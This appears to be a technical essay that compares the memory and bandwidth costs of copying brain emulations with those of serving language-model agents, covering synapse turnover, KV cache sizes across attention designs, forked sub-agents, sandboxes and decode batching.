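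The losses were concentrated among the newest spines, a third of which disappeared within the following week. Some sites also gained and lost spines repeatedly. About 1 percent of spines disappeared in four hours, which would add up to far more than 6 percent a week if every loss were permanent. A shared wiring record could therefore last longer than it would if spines were permanently lost at the four-hour rate.

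Studies in mice have found both slower and much faster change. In the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, *Long-term changes of spine dynamics and microglia after transient peripheral immune response* reports that about 5 percent of spines changed over four weeks in untreated animals, and less than 10 percent over eight. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* (Pfeiffer, Poll and colleagues, 2018) found that only 61 percent of spines in the hippocampus survived four days.

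Part of the hippocampal result comes from a sharper microscope. With the ordinary two-photon method, Pfeiffer and colleagues saw 75 percent of spines survive, because that method misses many small spines, which turn over fastest. The cortical studies used the ordinary method, so they may underestimate turnover too. But the hippocampal sample was only 14 branches in three mice, and the surgeons had to remove the cortex above them.

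A copy could handle turnover with a private list of its new synapses, at ten bytes each in the worked example. If p is the share of its synapses formed since copying, the copy needs 340 TB + p × 1,700 TB. None of these experiments lasted a year, so the last row below extrapolates from the 13-year-old macaque. The low figure applies if losses stop after four months, and the high one if they continue at the same rate.

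| Time since copying | Synapses replaced | Memory for each further copy | Share of the first copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1–6% | 360–440 TB | 21–26% |
| One month | 5–15% | 430–600 TB | 25–35% |
| One year | 13–34% | 560–920 TB | 33–54% |

These rough calculations use measurements from a few patches of cortex, and nobody has measured turnover across a whole brain. If every region changed as fast as the mouse hippocampus, another copy would need about 1,000 TB after four days. In regions that change at the same rate as cortex, sharing the wiring would still save a good deal of memory after a year.

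### Strengths drift even in silence

Synaptic strengths change faster than wiring. *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process* describes how individual synapses grow and shrink over several days while the distribution of sizes stays the same. *Remodeling and Tenacity of Inhibitory Synapses* (Rubinski and Ziv, 2015) reports the same pattern in synapses that suppress firing.

Much of this drift is unrelated to learning. In cultured neurons, a toxin that blocked nearly all firing only halved the rate of change, according to *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity*. If the remaining change is random noise, programmers might leave it out, or give every copy the same noise from one random-number generator. Neither approach would save much memory by itself, because copies with different experiences would still learn different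 things, and halving the typical difference between their synaptic strengths saves only about one bit per synapse.

It is hard to say how many synaptic strengths would differ after a day. Earlier studies of living animals mostly estimated spine size from brightness, according to *Environmental enrichment enhances patterning and remodeling of synaptic nanoarchitecture*, so direct measurements of changes caused by activity were missing. Chen and colleagues saw about 1.5 percent of the thinner spines change length by 15 percent or more in a week. But synaptic strength depends mainly on the size of the spine's head, so spine length is a poor measure of it.

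Small differences in synapse size may not matter. Bartol's 26 distinguishable sizes span a sixtyfold range, so each step is about 18 percent. If only a tenth of synapses had changed by a step or more, a copy could store one bit per synapse to mark which had changed, plus two bytes for each new value. That would take 55 TB instead of 340 TB, or about 190 TB if half the synapses had changed. The software would still have to accumulate smaller changes somewhere, or gradual learning would never add up to a full step.

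### Why batching helps so little

Language-model agents share computation as well as memory, because a processor can read the weights once to produce the next token for many sessions. Copies of an emulation have no equally large set of shared values. Each copy has its own values for how a signal affects the next neuron, so a processor has to read them separately for each copy.

Whether the software reads every synapse or only the active ones makes a large difference. The next table compares both methods for one 170 TB emulation on 591 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which have a combined peak bandwidth of about 4,700 TB per second. The second column assumes one signal per synapse per second and the earlier estimate of 64 bytes moved per signal.

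| | Every synapse, every millisecond | Only when a signal arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse visits per simulated second | 170 quadrillion | 170 trillion |
| Bytes moved per visit | 1 | 64 |
| Total traffic | 170,000 TB | 11,000 TB |
| Time at peak bandwidth | 36 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

The first method runs at about 1/36 of the speed of a living brain. The same number of Rubin GPUs would raise that to about 1/15 at NVIDIA's revised bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, or 1/13 at the 22 TB/s it first announced. Using time steps of 0.1 milliseconds would make the simulation ten times slower on either chip. The second method removes 94 percent of the memory traffic, but its reads are scattered. If they reach 10 to 30 percent of peak bandwidth, a simulated second would take 8 to 23 seconds.

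If all of a neuron's outgoing synapses were stored side by side, the processor could read and rewrite one byte for each, and the traffic would fall to 340 TB per second, or 7 percent of the peak. But a neuron's targets are spread over several GPUs, so a real system would fall between the two estimates.

Copies could share a read of the wiring only when the same neuron fired in more than one of them at nearly the same moment. A neuron that fires once a second has a one in a thousand chance of firing in any given millisecond. When it fires in one of ten independent copies, the chance that it also fires in at least one of the other nine in that millisecond is about 0.9 percent. A thousand copies would save about 37 percent of the wiring reads, but each copy would still have to read its own values, and in the worked example the copies would fill nearly 1.2 million GPUs.

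Sharing wiring can move the bottleneck from memory capacity to bandwidth. Ten copies with separate wiring would fill about 59,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and each copy would run at 0.4 to 1.3 times the speed of a living brain, assuming 64 bytes per signal and 10 to 30 percent of peak bandwidth. Sharing the wiring would cut the hardware to 16,500 GPUs and the speed to 0.12 to 0.36 times that of a living brain. Both fall by a factor of about 3.6, so each GPU still simulates the same amount of brain time. Sharing therefore helps an operator who wants many slow copies, but it helps one who needs full speed only if the software moves fewer bytes per signal or the chips have more bandwidth relative to their capacity.

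### The economics of short-lived copies

The two best-known accounts of an economy of copied emulations do not consider shared memory. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes copying an emulation, or "em", into blank hardware, where the copy starts with the original's memories and then has its own experiences. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, treats computing power as the scarce resource. Both expect competition to push wages down towards the cost of hardware. Hanson puts most wages within a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities.

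Shulman and Hanson also expect large numbers of short-lived copies, which would gain most from copy-on-write. Shulman imagines an operator saving an emulation at its most alert, copying it for each short task and deleting the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson calls such copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work, at a half or a third of the usual cost. Many of their tasks would take an hour of the copy's own time.

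Copy-on-write could greatly reduce the memory a spur needs. If a tenth of its synaptic strengths and 1 percent of its wiring have changed by the end of its task, it would need about 80 TB, including the neurons' own variables and recent firing times. That is roughly a twentieth of what the first copy needs. Neither author makes this calculation, and the tenth is a guess. The memory of one full emulation would hold about 21 such spurs, but they would have to share the same bandwidth.

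Hanson points out on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that slowing an emulation down does not reduce the memory it needs, so very slow emulations would cost more per unit of thought. He expected this to matter only at extremely low speeds. AI Impacts reports his estimate that the slowest emulations would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, based partly on the prices of ordinary memory and disks. With the state in HBM and event-driven software, storing the unpruned state takes about eight times as many H100s as the processing, even at human speed, so sharing memory would save far more than slowing down.

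The savings would favour closely related copies over unrelated emulations, which have no wiring in common. They would also favour copies willing to be deleted often. Shulman suggests replacing each copy with a fresh one after it has worked briefly, to stop its values from drifting. This would also restore the shared memory. Shulman argues that in a market this competitive, even a modest productivity advantage could let one lineage outbid the rest, and cheaper memory might provide that advantage.

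Resetting a copy also deletes what it has learned. Hanson writes in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks into one mind with all their skills. An operator would have to either store the growing differences between copies or lose the experience that produced them.

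## How much memory does one more language-model agent need?

The 3.5 GB used so far for an agent's KV cache is the figure for GPT-oss 120B with a context of 100,000 tokens. For the same context, Meta's small Llama 3 8B needs 13 GB, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has nearly 70 times as many weights, needs only 0.09 GB. The design of the attention layers therefore affects the size of the cache far more than the size of the model does.

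### The formula

The size of a conventional cache is a product of six terms:

cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each attention layer computes its own keys and values. Each of these layers has several attention heads working in parallel. A head's key is a list of numbers, often 128 of them, and its value is another list of the same length. That length is the head dimension, and the factor of 2 counts the two lists. Queries need no storage because the model uses each token's query only while processing that token. Many models store their caches as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each.

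Harvard Edge's *KV-Cache*, an online tutorial, applies the formula to Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 131 KB per token

That is about 33,000 times the size of the token's text. A context of 131,072 tokens needs 17 GB by this formula, but the tutorial's simulated tables show 77 GB. The larger figure is close to the 69 GB the model would need if each of its 32 query heads had its own keys and values, an assumption the tutorial warns against.

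GPT-oss 120B has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 64 numbers. Half the layers use only the last 128 tokens, so only the other 18 add to the cache as the context grows. The formula then gives 36,864 bytes per token, or 3.7 GB for 100,000 tokens, close to the 3.5 GB that Denneman's figures imply.

Operators use this memory for a cache so that the model processes each token only once. Without a cache, the model would have to process the whole context again for every new token. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, a collection of recorded coding sessions, gives medians of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request. A request of that size would require processing about 63 million tokens without a cache.

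### Smaller entries, and fewer of them

In ordinary attention, every query head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one key-value head. Llama 3 8B has four query heads for each key-value head, which cuts its cache from 524 KB to 131 KB per token.

DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, used a different method called latent attention. For each token, a layer stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which every head can work out its own key and value. Another 64 numbers record the token's position. In the formula, 576 takes the place of 2 × heads × head dimension:

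61 layers × 576 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes, or 70 KB per token

That comes to 7 GB at 100,000 tokens, about half of what the much smaller Llama model needs.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next generation of models, designed for contexts of a million tokens. In V4 Pro, the larger of the two models, each cache entry is one list of 512 numbers that every attention head uses as both key and value. The model also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, storing one entry for every 4 tokens in 30 of its 61 layers and one for every 128 in the other 31. The 30 less compressed layers add an index key of 128 numbers to each entry, which the model uses to pick out the 1,024 entries most relevant to the current token. Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens unmerged, so recent text stays exact.

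Most numbers in an entry take up one byte, the 64 that carry position take up two, and those in the index keys take up half a byte. An entry therefore needs 576 bytes, plus 64 for its index key if it has one:

30 × 640 / 4 + 31 × 576 / 128 ≈ 4,940 bytes, or about 5 KB per token

Two published figures support this result. DeepSeek says the V4 cache is roughly 2 percent the size of the cache in a common design with eight key-value heads. That design would need 250 KB per token over 61 layers. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, calculate that V4's cache for a context of about a million tokens takes 9.62 GiB (10.3 GB) at 16 bits per number, and about half that at the precision they use in practice.

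V4.1 Flash also shares entries between layers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), only four of its 40 layers produce entries for the whole context. Three of them store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one per token, so each token adds 2.5 entries. The first two layers use only recent text, and the other 34 reuse entries from the four. At four bits per number, an entry with its index key and scaling factors takes 356 bytes, so each token adds 890 bytes, which matches DeepSeek's own figure. The company's first model needed 437 times as much, or about 389 KB per token.

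Merging tokens discards detail, and DeepSeek's tests provide only indirect evidence of how much this matters. On LongBench-V2, a test of long-context ability, V4.1 Flash scored 45.2 before its final training, compared with 44.7 for V4 Flash and 51.5 for V4 Pro. V4.1 Flash therefore did no worse than V4 Flash while using about a quarter as much cache. But it also has nearly twice as many weights and newer training data, and either could have made up for a loss in performance caused by merging.

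Picking out the relevant entries reduces reading and calculation but saves no memory, because the model has to keep every entry in case a later token needs it. The index keys also make the cache larger. DeepSeek V3.2 added them to V3's latent attention, and vLLM's estimate for that design works out to 86 KB per token, compared with 70 KB for V3 at the same precision.

### Layers whose memory does not grow

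Some layers don't store an entry for each token. In Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a design from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a head stores its history in one table of fixed size. As *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains, the head uses each new token's key to look up the value that the table currently gives, compares it with the new value, and writes the difference into the table. Older information gradually fades. Because the table can hold only a limited amount of detail, designers usually combine these layers with others that keep an entry for every token.

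A common ratio is about three fixed-size layers to one full layer. The AliceAI model uses it, and *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) lists 48 fixed-size and 16 full layers for Qwen3.8 27B, and 20 and 7 for Kimi Linear. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which describes the company's open-weight 2.8-trillion-parameter model, lists 69 fixed-size layers (KDA) and 24 full layers (latent attention).

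K3's memory therefore has two parts. The 24 latent layers add 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token, which SGLang, another open-source program for running models, gives as 27 KB. The 69 KDA layers have 96 heads each, with a table of 128 by 128 numbers per head. At four bytes per number, these tables take up 434 MB regardless of context length. SGLang's figure of 54 MB per GPU fits this total if the tables are split across eight GPUs.

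| Context | Latent layers | KDA layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tokens | 0.83 GB | 0.43 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 2.8 GB | 0.43 GB | 3.2 GB |
| 1 million tokens | 27.6 GB | 0.43 GB | 28.1 GB |

With ordinary attention in all 93 layers, K3 would need 4.6 MB per token, or 457 GB for an agent with 100,000 tokens of context, which is more than the 288 GB on a Rubin GPU. With K3's actual design, the same GPU could hold a few agents with a million tokens of context each and have more than half its memory free.

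The fixed tables save memory only when the context is longer than about 5,500 tokens. At that length, a latent layer needs 6.3 MB, the same as a KDA layer takes up at any length. A K3 agent that has read only a page of text would use less memory if all its layers used latent attention.

The table assumes that the hardware stores only one copy of each agent's latent entries. All heads read the same entries, so an operator who splits K3's heads over eight GPUs has to store a full copy on each. An agent with 100,000 tokens would then need about 22.5 GB in total. Operators can avoid the duplication by assigning each session to one GPU, as vLLM's suggested setup for DeepSeek V4 does.

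The layers that keep a full record limit how much memory a mixed design can save. If a quarter of the layers keep one, the cache cannot shrink to much less than a quarter of its original size, however compact the others are. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) measured 6.47 GB for one mixed model at 128,000 tokens, compared with 18.6 GB for the same model with full attention in every layer. The layers in *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) compress the older context to 1/1,024 of its original entries, which brings their cache close to a fixed size, although it still grows in proportion to the text.

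Designers have not settled on one approach. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps the 69 KDA layers but replaces the 24 latent layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. If the new layers store the same entries as DeepSeek V3.2, the part of the cache that grows with context length rises to about 34 KB per token.

The next table compares the designs. A dash marks a context longer than the model supports.

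| Model | Attention design | Memory per token | 30,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, if it had no grouping | Ordinary | 524 KB | 15.7 GB | 52 GB | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Grouped heads | 131 KB | 3.9 GB | 13 GB | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | Latent | 70 KB | 2.1 GB | 7.0 GB | – |
| GPT-oss 120B | Grouped heads, half the layers short-range | 37 KB | 1.1 GB | 3.7 GB | – |
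| Kimi K3 | Latent and fixed-size layers | 28 KB + 434 MB fixed | 1.3 GB | 3.2 GB | 28 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Merged tokens | 4.9 KB | 0.15 GB | 0.49 GB | 4.9 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Merged tokens, shared layers, 4-bit numbers | 0.89 KB | 0.03 GB | 0.09 GB | 0.89 GB |

The two DeepSeek V4 models also need a fixed block of memory for the most recent tokens. In V4 Pro, the last 128 tokens take up about 4.5 MB, and tokens waiting to be merged take up somewhat more.

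Some current models still use large caches. Google's Gemma 4, in the version that *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) tests, needs 3.5 GB for 32,000 tokens. Layers that use only recent text take up 0.84 GB of this, and the rest grows by about 82 KB per token. The model itself is about 62 GB, and each agent would need a 9 GB cache at 100,000 tokens, nearly three times as much as with K3. Part of that is avoidable. Gemma's long-range layers derive keys and values from the same numbers, but the software normally stores them separately. The paper's method stores the common part once, which cuts the long-range cache by 37.5 percent without changing the results.

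### Fewer bits per number

An operator can also shrink an existing model's cache by rounding the numbers in it. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the cache, and going to 4 bits cuts it to a little over a quarter of its original size, because each small group of numbers also needs a scaling factor.

Rana, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache*, tested 4-bit caching at the chip company AMD on MiniMax-M2.5, a model with 62 attention layers. The first two and last two layers are the most sensitive to rounding, so the engineers left them at 16 bits and stored the other 58 at 4 bits. Each head in those 58 layers took up 134 bytes per token instead of 512. The whole cache shrank by a factor of 3.2, so the same GPU memory held 648,000 tokens instead of 201,000, enough for six agents with 100,000 tokens each instead of two. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the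 16-bit version on all three benchmarks.

DeepSeek used 4-bit entries during V4.1 Flash's final training so that the model could adapt to the rounding. It reports only marginal losses, though it kept 8 bits for the cache of recent tokens, which proved more sensitive. Both results come from companies that benefit from smaller caches, and a benchmark can miss errors that build up over a long task. Even so, a one-point loss is small for a threefold saving in memory. Rounding that far would help little with V4.1 Flash, whose cache is already at 4 bits.

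### What forked agents share

A cache entry depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, and it doesn't change once the model has computed it. Two agents whose contexts begin with the same text therefore have identical entries for that text and can share one stored copy for as long as they run. Copies of an emulation could also share memory at first, but they would lose much of that saving within seconds.

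Serving software can share entries easily because it stores the cache in blocks, a technique that began with PagedAttention in 2023. Older servers reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each session, large enough for the longest context allowed. If that limit was a million tokens, an agent using 100,000 tokens would leave nine tenths of its reserved memory empty. PagedAttention allocates small blocks as the context grows and keeps a table of where each block is. Harvard Edge compares this to how an operating system manages a program's memory.

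Two agents' tables can point to the same block, so forking an agent takes little more than copying its table. vLLM uses 256-token blocks for DeepSeek V4. A match has to end at a block boundary, so a new agent may have to recompute up to 255 tokens it could otherwise have shared.

Suppose that an agent with 100,000 tokens of context splits into 100 sub-agents, each of which adds 10,000 tokens of its own. With DeepSeek V3, the shared context takes up 7.0 GB and each sub-agent adds 0.70 GB:

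7.0 GB + 100 × 0.70 GB = 77 GB

Without sharing, each sub-agent would need its own entries for all 110,000 tokens, and the total would be 773 GB.

| Model | Shared context | Each sub-agent adds | Total with sharing | Total without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 GB | 0.70 GB | 77 GB | 773 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 GB | 0.71 GB | 74 GB | 348 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5 GB | 0.05–0.07 GB | 6–8 GB | 55–57 GB |

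K3 needs less than half as much memory as V3 for a single long context, but it has almost no advantage for sub-agents. Its KDA tables change with every token, so each sub-agent needs its own 434 MB as soon as it reads something new. One of Hanson's short-lived emulation copies would need about 80 TB, more than 100,000 times as much as a K3 sub-agent.

An operator could instead start each sub-agent with a short briefing and no inherited context. This would save only the shared part, at most 7 GB out of 77 GB with V3, because each sub-agent would still need memory for its own 10,000 tokens. The briefings would also take up some memory. However, sub-agents run faster with a short context.

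Sharing stops at the first difference between two contexts. If the agent software puts the current time at the top of the instructions, every later entry differs, even where the text is the same. Replacing old messages with a shorter summary has the same effect. Programmers who want to share memory therefore put fixed instructions first and add new material only at the end.

Agents that work for different people have less in common. In the sessions that Rana and colleagues replayed, about 12,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions were identical for all users. Sharing them would save 12 percent of the growing cache of an agent with 100,000 tokens of context, or about 330 MB with K3.

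### How long agent contexts are

The 100,000 tokens assumed so far are realistic for agents that write software. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, recorded 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the users' consent. Half of the requests to the model contained more than 142,000 tokens. In 44 percent of the sessions, the main agent started sub-agents.

SemiAnalysis selected these sessions to test hardware under load, and its selection rules affect the median. Each session had to contain at least 20 requests, which excluded quick questions. SemiAnalysis also left out sessions with more than ten sub-agents at a time and inputs above 990,000 tokens. The median is taken over requests, so long sessions count for more because they make the most requests. The median for all agents at work is probably lower.

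Rana and colleagues replayed 739 recorded Claude Code sessions with contexts of a similar size, about 100,000 tokens. About 95 percent of the context carried over from one turn to the next, so a typical turn added perhaps 5,000 tokens. With K3, that adds about 140 MB to an agent's cache per turn.

Other kinds of work need much less. The 854 MB cache of Denneman's purchasing agent holds about 24,000 tokens, so the 30,000-token column in the table of designs is a better guide for such agents.

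Anthropic does not publish the attention design of Claude, so these recordings cannot show how much memory the sessions used. Among open models, 142,000 tokens would need 10 GB in DeepSeek V3, 4.4 GB in K3, 0.7 GB in V4 Pro and 0.13 GB in V4.1 Flash. A 170 TB emulation is about 39,000 times as large as the K3 agent and 1.3 million times as large as the V4.1 Flash agent. If the K3 agent filled its million-token context, the emulation would be about 6,000 times as large.

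### The computer an agent works on

An agent that writes and runs programs also needs a computer to run them on. Operators usually provide a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and software, so that a mistake cannot damage anything else. A sandbox uses ordinary DRAM and processor time but no HBM.

DeepSeek ran millions of sandboxes at once while training V4.1 Flash. Its engineers raised the number of containers (a lightweight type of sandbox) that one server could run before performance suffered from about 1,000 to more than 2,500. They did this partly by allocating the containers more memory in total than the server had, since few containers use their full allowance at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* does not give the size of the servers. If a server had 3 TB of DRAM, the cap that SemiAnalysis sets for many of the servers in its tests, 2,500 containers would have about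 1.2 GB each, or 0.6 GB if it had 1.5 TB.

Training tasks may be a poor guide to how much memory an agent needs for everyday work. DeepSeek builds the environments for its training tasks in bulk, while a user's agent might open a web browser or compile a large program, either of which can take several gigabytes. Some operators also prefer the stronger isolation of virtual machines, each of which needs memory for its own operating system. Moonshot trained K3 in 51 million small virtual machines, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

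For the most compact models, the sandbox is larger than the agent's cache. At 100,000 tokens, a V4.1 Flash agent has 89 MB of cache in HBM and might have 1.2 GB of sandbox in DRAM, 13 times as much. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has enough HBM for more than 200,000 of these caches after loading the weights, but its 54 TB of DRAM would hold only 45,000 of the sandboxes. DeepSeek avoids this limit during training by running the sandboxes on machines outside its GPU pool.

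An emulation that worked at a computer would also need a sandbox, but the sandbox's 1.2 GB would add less than 0.001% to the emulation's 170 TB.

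## How many agents can one set of weights serve at a useful speed?

A group of GPUs can hold many more agents than it can run quickly. Each agent adds work that the hardware has to finish before any agent gets its next token, so an operator has to choose between many slow agents and fewer fast ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, sets 30 tokens a second as the lowest of three target speeds in its benchmark for agents. That is roughly 22 words a second, far faster than people read, but an agent that reasons for 10,000 tokens before each action would still need five and a half minutes per action.

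### The time for one step

In decode, the hardware produces one token for every agent in the batch and then starts again. Each step requires one read of the weights, one read of every agent's cache, and the arithmetic. For a batch of B agents:

step time = the larger of (W + B × S) / bandwidth and B × 2 × N / compute rate

W is the bytes of weights that the GPUs read, S is the bytes of cache they read for each agent, and N is the number of weights used to produce one token. The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per weight. The formula uses the larger time instead of the sum because a GPU can fetch the next numbers while it calculates with the ones it already has. Each agent gets one token per step, so a step of 20 milliseconds gives every agent 50 tokens a second.

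Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, did this kind of accounting at Google for PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, added prices and network delays to find the fastest service an operator can offer at a given cost.

One of Erdil's examples is Mistral Large 2, which uses all of its 123 billion weights for every token. The weights take up 244 GB, and each token of context adds 360 KB of cache. Eight H100s can hold the model. At their peak rates, they can read 26.4 TB per second from memory and perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

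With short contexts and a small batch, reading the weights takes most of the time. One read takes 9.2 milliseconds, so each agent gets up to 108 tokens a second with either two agents or twenty. Doubling the batch roughly doubles the total output and barely slows each agent.

The arithmetic takes only 0.03 milliseconds per agent, but it grows with the batch and catches up with the weight read at about 300 agents. Erdil derives this balance point:

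balance point = bytes per weight × compute rate / (2 × bandwidth)

The balance point doesn't depend on the size of the model. For an H100, it is 303 agents at either 16 or 8 bits per weight, because halving the precision doubles the compute rate. Adding agents beyond that point slows all of them without reducing the GPU time used per token.

At 100,000 tokens of context, however, each Mistral agent has a 36 GB cache, so the caches of just seven agents take up more memory than the weights. The eight GPUs have room for only 11 such agents. Reading the weights and all 11 caches takes 24 milliseconds, so each agent gets 41 tokens a second. More memory would allow a larger batch, but total output could not exceed 733 tokens a second, which is the memory bandwidth divided by 36 GB. Erdil calculates that the cache reads alone cost $6.06 per million tokens when an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

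| What takes the most time | When it happens | Total output as the batch grows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | Small batch, short contexts | Rises in proportion to the batch |
| Reading caches | Long contexts | Levels off at bandwidth / S |
| Arithmetic | Large batch, short contexts | Levels off at compute rate / 2N |

Cache reads and arithmetic both grow in proportion to the batch size, so the batch size doesn't affect which of them is the tighter limit. That depends only on the context length and the model's design. For Mistral Large 2 on H100s, cache reads become the tighter limit at about 2,200 tokens of context, which an agent passes almost immediately.

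Pope and colleagues had already found the same problem with much shorter texts. For a model with more than 500 billion weights and ordinary attention, the caches for 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens each would take up 3 TB, three times the size of the weights. The processors would be nearly idle while the caches loaded from memory.

Real services rarely stay in the first regime for long. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests by Zhuang and colleagues in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. If reading the weights had accounted for the whole cost, the saving would have been sixfold. Sometimes memory runs out before the batch reaches even eight requests, as *FlashAccel* (2026) reports for Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, on a single H100.

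### Why mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the weights into groups (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but it reduces the reading of weights from memory much less, because different agents' tokens go through different experts.

If each token uses one expert in s, and the choices are random, the share of expert weights that a batch of B agents needs is:

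share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^B

With s = 32, one agent needs 3 percent of the expert weights, ten agents need 27 percent, and 100 agents need 96 percent. Beyond that, the GPUs read nearly the whole model at every step, although each token uses only a small part of it. The batch therefore has to be much larger before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights.

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token, a ratio of about 18. Its balance point on H100s is therefore around 5,500 agents with short contexts, compared with 303 for a model that uses all its weights. Operators usually run far fewer, because a larger batch also sends more data between GPUs, which slows every agent down. In Erdil's model, which weighs speed against price, DeepSeek V3 serves 247 requests on 54 H100s, and Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights, serves 58 on eight.

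With long contexts, the caches overtake the weights at a much smaller batch size, W / S. The next table gives this batch size for agents with 100,000-token contexts, assuming Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take half a byte each.

| Model | Weights | Cache per agent | Agents at which caches overtake weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 244 GB | 36 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 GB | 7.0 GB | about 95 |
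| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 3.2 GB | about 440 |

Bigger models with smaller caches therefore give an advantage to operators who can serve hundreds of agents at once from one set of weights. A company with only a few users pays nearly the full cost of reading K3's weights for each of them.

### A full rack

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack has 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, or 20.7 TB in total, according to the company's benchmark page *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*. Together the GPUs can read 576 TB per second. Storing one set of DeepSeek V3 weights at one byte per weight leaves about 20 TB, enough for about 2,850 agents at 7 GB each.

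| Agents | Memory read per step | Step time | Tokens per second for each agent | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 TB | 2.4 ms | 420 | 42,000 |
| 500 | 4.2 TB | 7.3 ms | 140 | 69,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 TB | 13 ms | 75 | 75,000 |
| 2,850 | 20.7 TB | 36 ms | 28 | 79,000 |

Going from 1,000 agents to 2,850 raises the rack's output by only 6 percent and cuts each agent's speed by almost two thirds. An operator would fill the rack mainly to hold agents that are idle while they wait for something, such as a test run. Erdil makes the same point about the H100, where even unlimited memory would not help an operator who wants to give every user more than 41 tokens a second.

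The eight or so racks that one 170 TB emulation would fill could hold about 23,000 of these agents instead.

The speeds in the table are upper limits. Erdil assumes that GPUs sustain about 75 percent of their peak bandwidth, which would bring the full rack down to 21 tokens a second per agent. GPUs that share a model also have to exchange results about four times in every layer. By his figures for the H100, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and starting the next calculation takes about 4 more. Over 61 layers, this adds 2.6 milliseconds to every step. The delay hardly matters with 2,850 agents, but with 100 it cuts their speed from 420 tokens a second to about 200.

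Because of these delays, adding GPUs can't make an agent arbitrarily fast. Splitting the model across more GPUs shortens the reads but slows the exchanges. Better software can remove some of the waiting. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decoding process into one continuous job for the GPU. On a single server of the first Blackwell generation, TileRT reached 500 tokens a second per user with a model of 744 billion weights, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with conventional software.

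The formula also leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which matters for DeepSeek V3 because each of its 128 attention heads processes the compressed entries of the whole context. At 100,000 tokens, Erdil's method gives about 1.6 trillion operations for each new token, more than 20 times as many as the weights require. This is roughly 230 operations per byte of cache, and an H100 can perform about 300 in the time it takes to read a byte, so arithmetic and bandwidth limit the model almost equally. Erdil finds that models with latent attention often reach the arithmetic limit first, at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

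### Reading less than the whole cache

The limit of 28 tokens a second holds only if the GPUs read every cache in full. Sparse attention raises the limit by reading only the cache entries most relevant to the current token.

The layout of DeepSeek V4 Pro, described earlier, allows an estimate of the saving. An agent with 100,000 tokens of context has 494 MB of cache, plus a few megabytes for the most recent tokens. To produce one token, the GPUs need:

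- 48 MB of index keys, which they have to search in full to find the relevant entries
- 18 MB for the 1,024 entries chosen in each of 30 layers
- 14 MB for the 31 layers that merge 128 tokens into one entry
- 4.5 MB for the last 128 tokens

The total is about 84 MB, a sixth of what the agent has in memory. If such caches filled the rack, the limit on each agent's speed would rise about sixfold, to about 160 tokens a second before counting the weights. The rack would hold about 40,000 of these agents, so arithmetic or the network might well limit them before they reached that speed. Sparse attention also becomes less effective as the context grows, because index keys make up more of the reading. At a million tokens, they make up three quarters of it.

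Operators can also get more than one token from each read of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. The system accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely it was under each model. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and uses the large model to choose a replacement for the rejected token. The resulting text has the same statistical properties as text generated by the large model alone.

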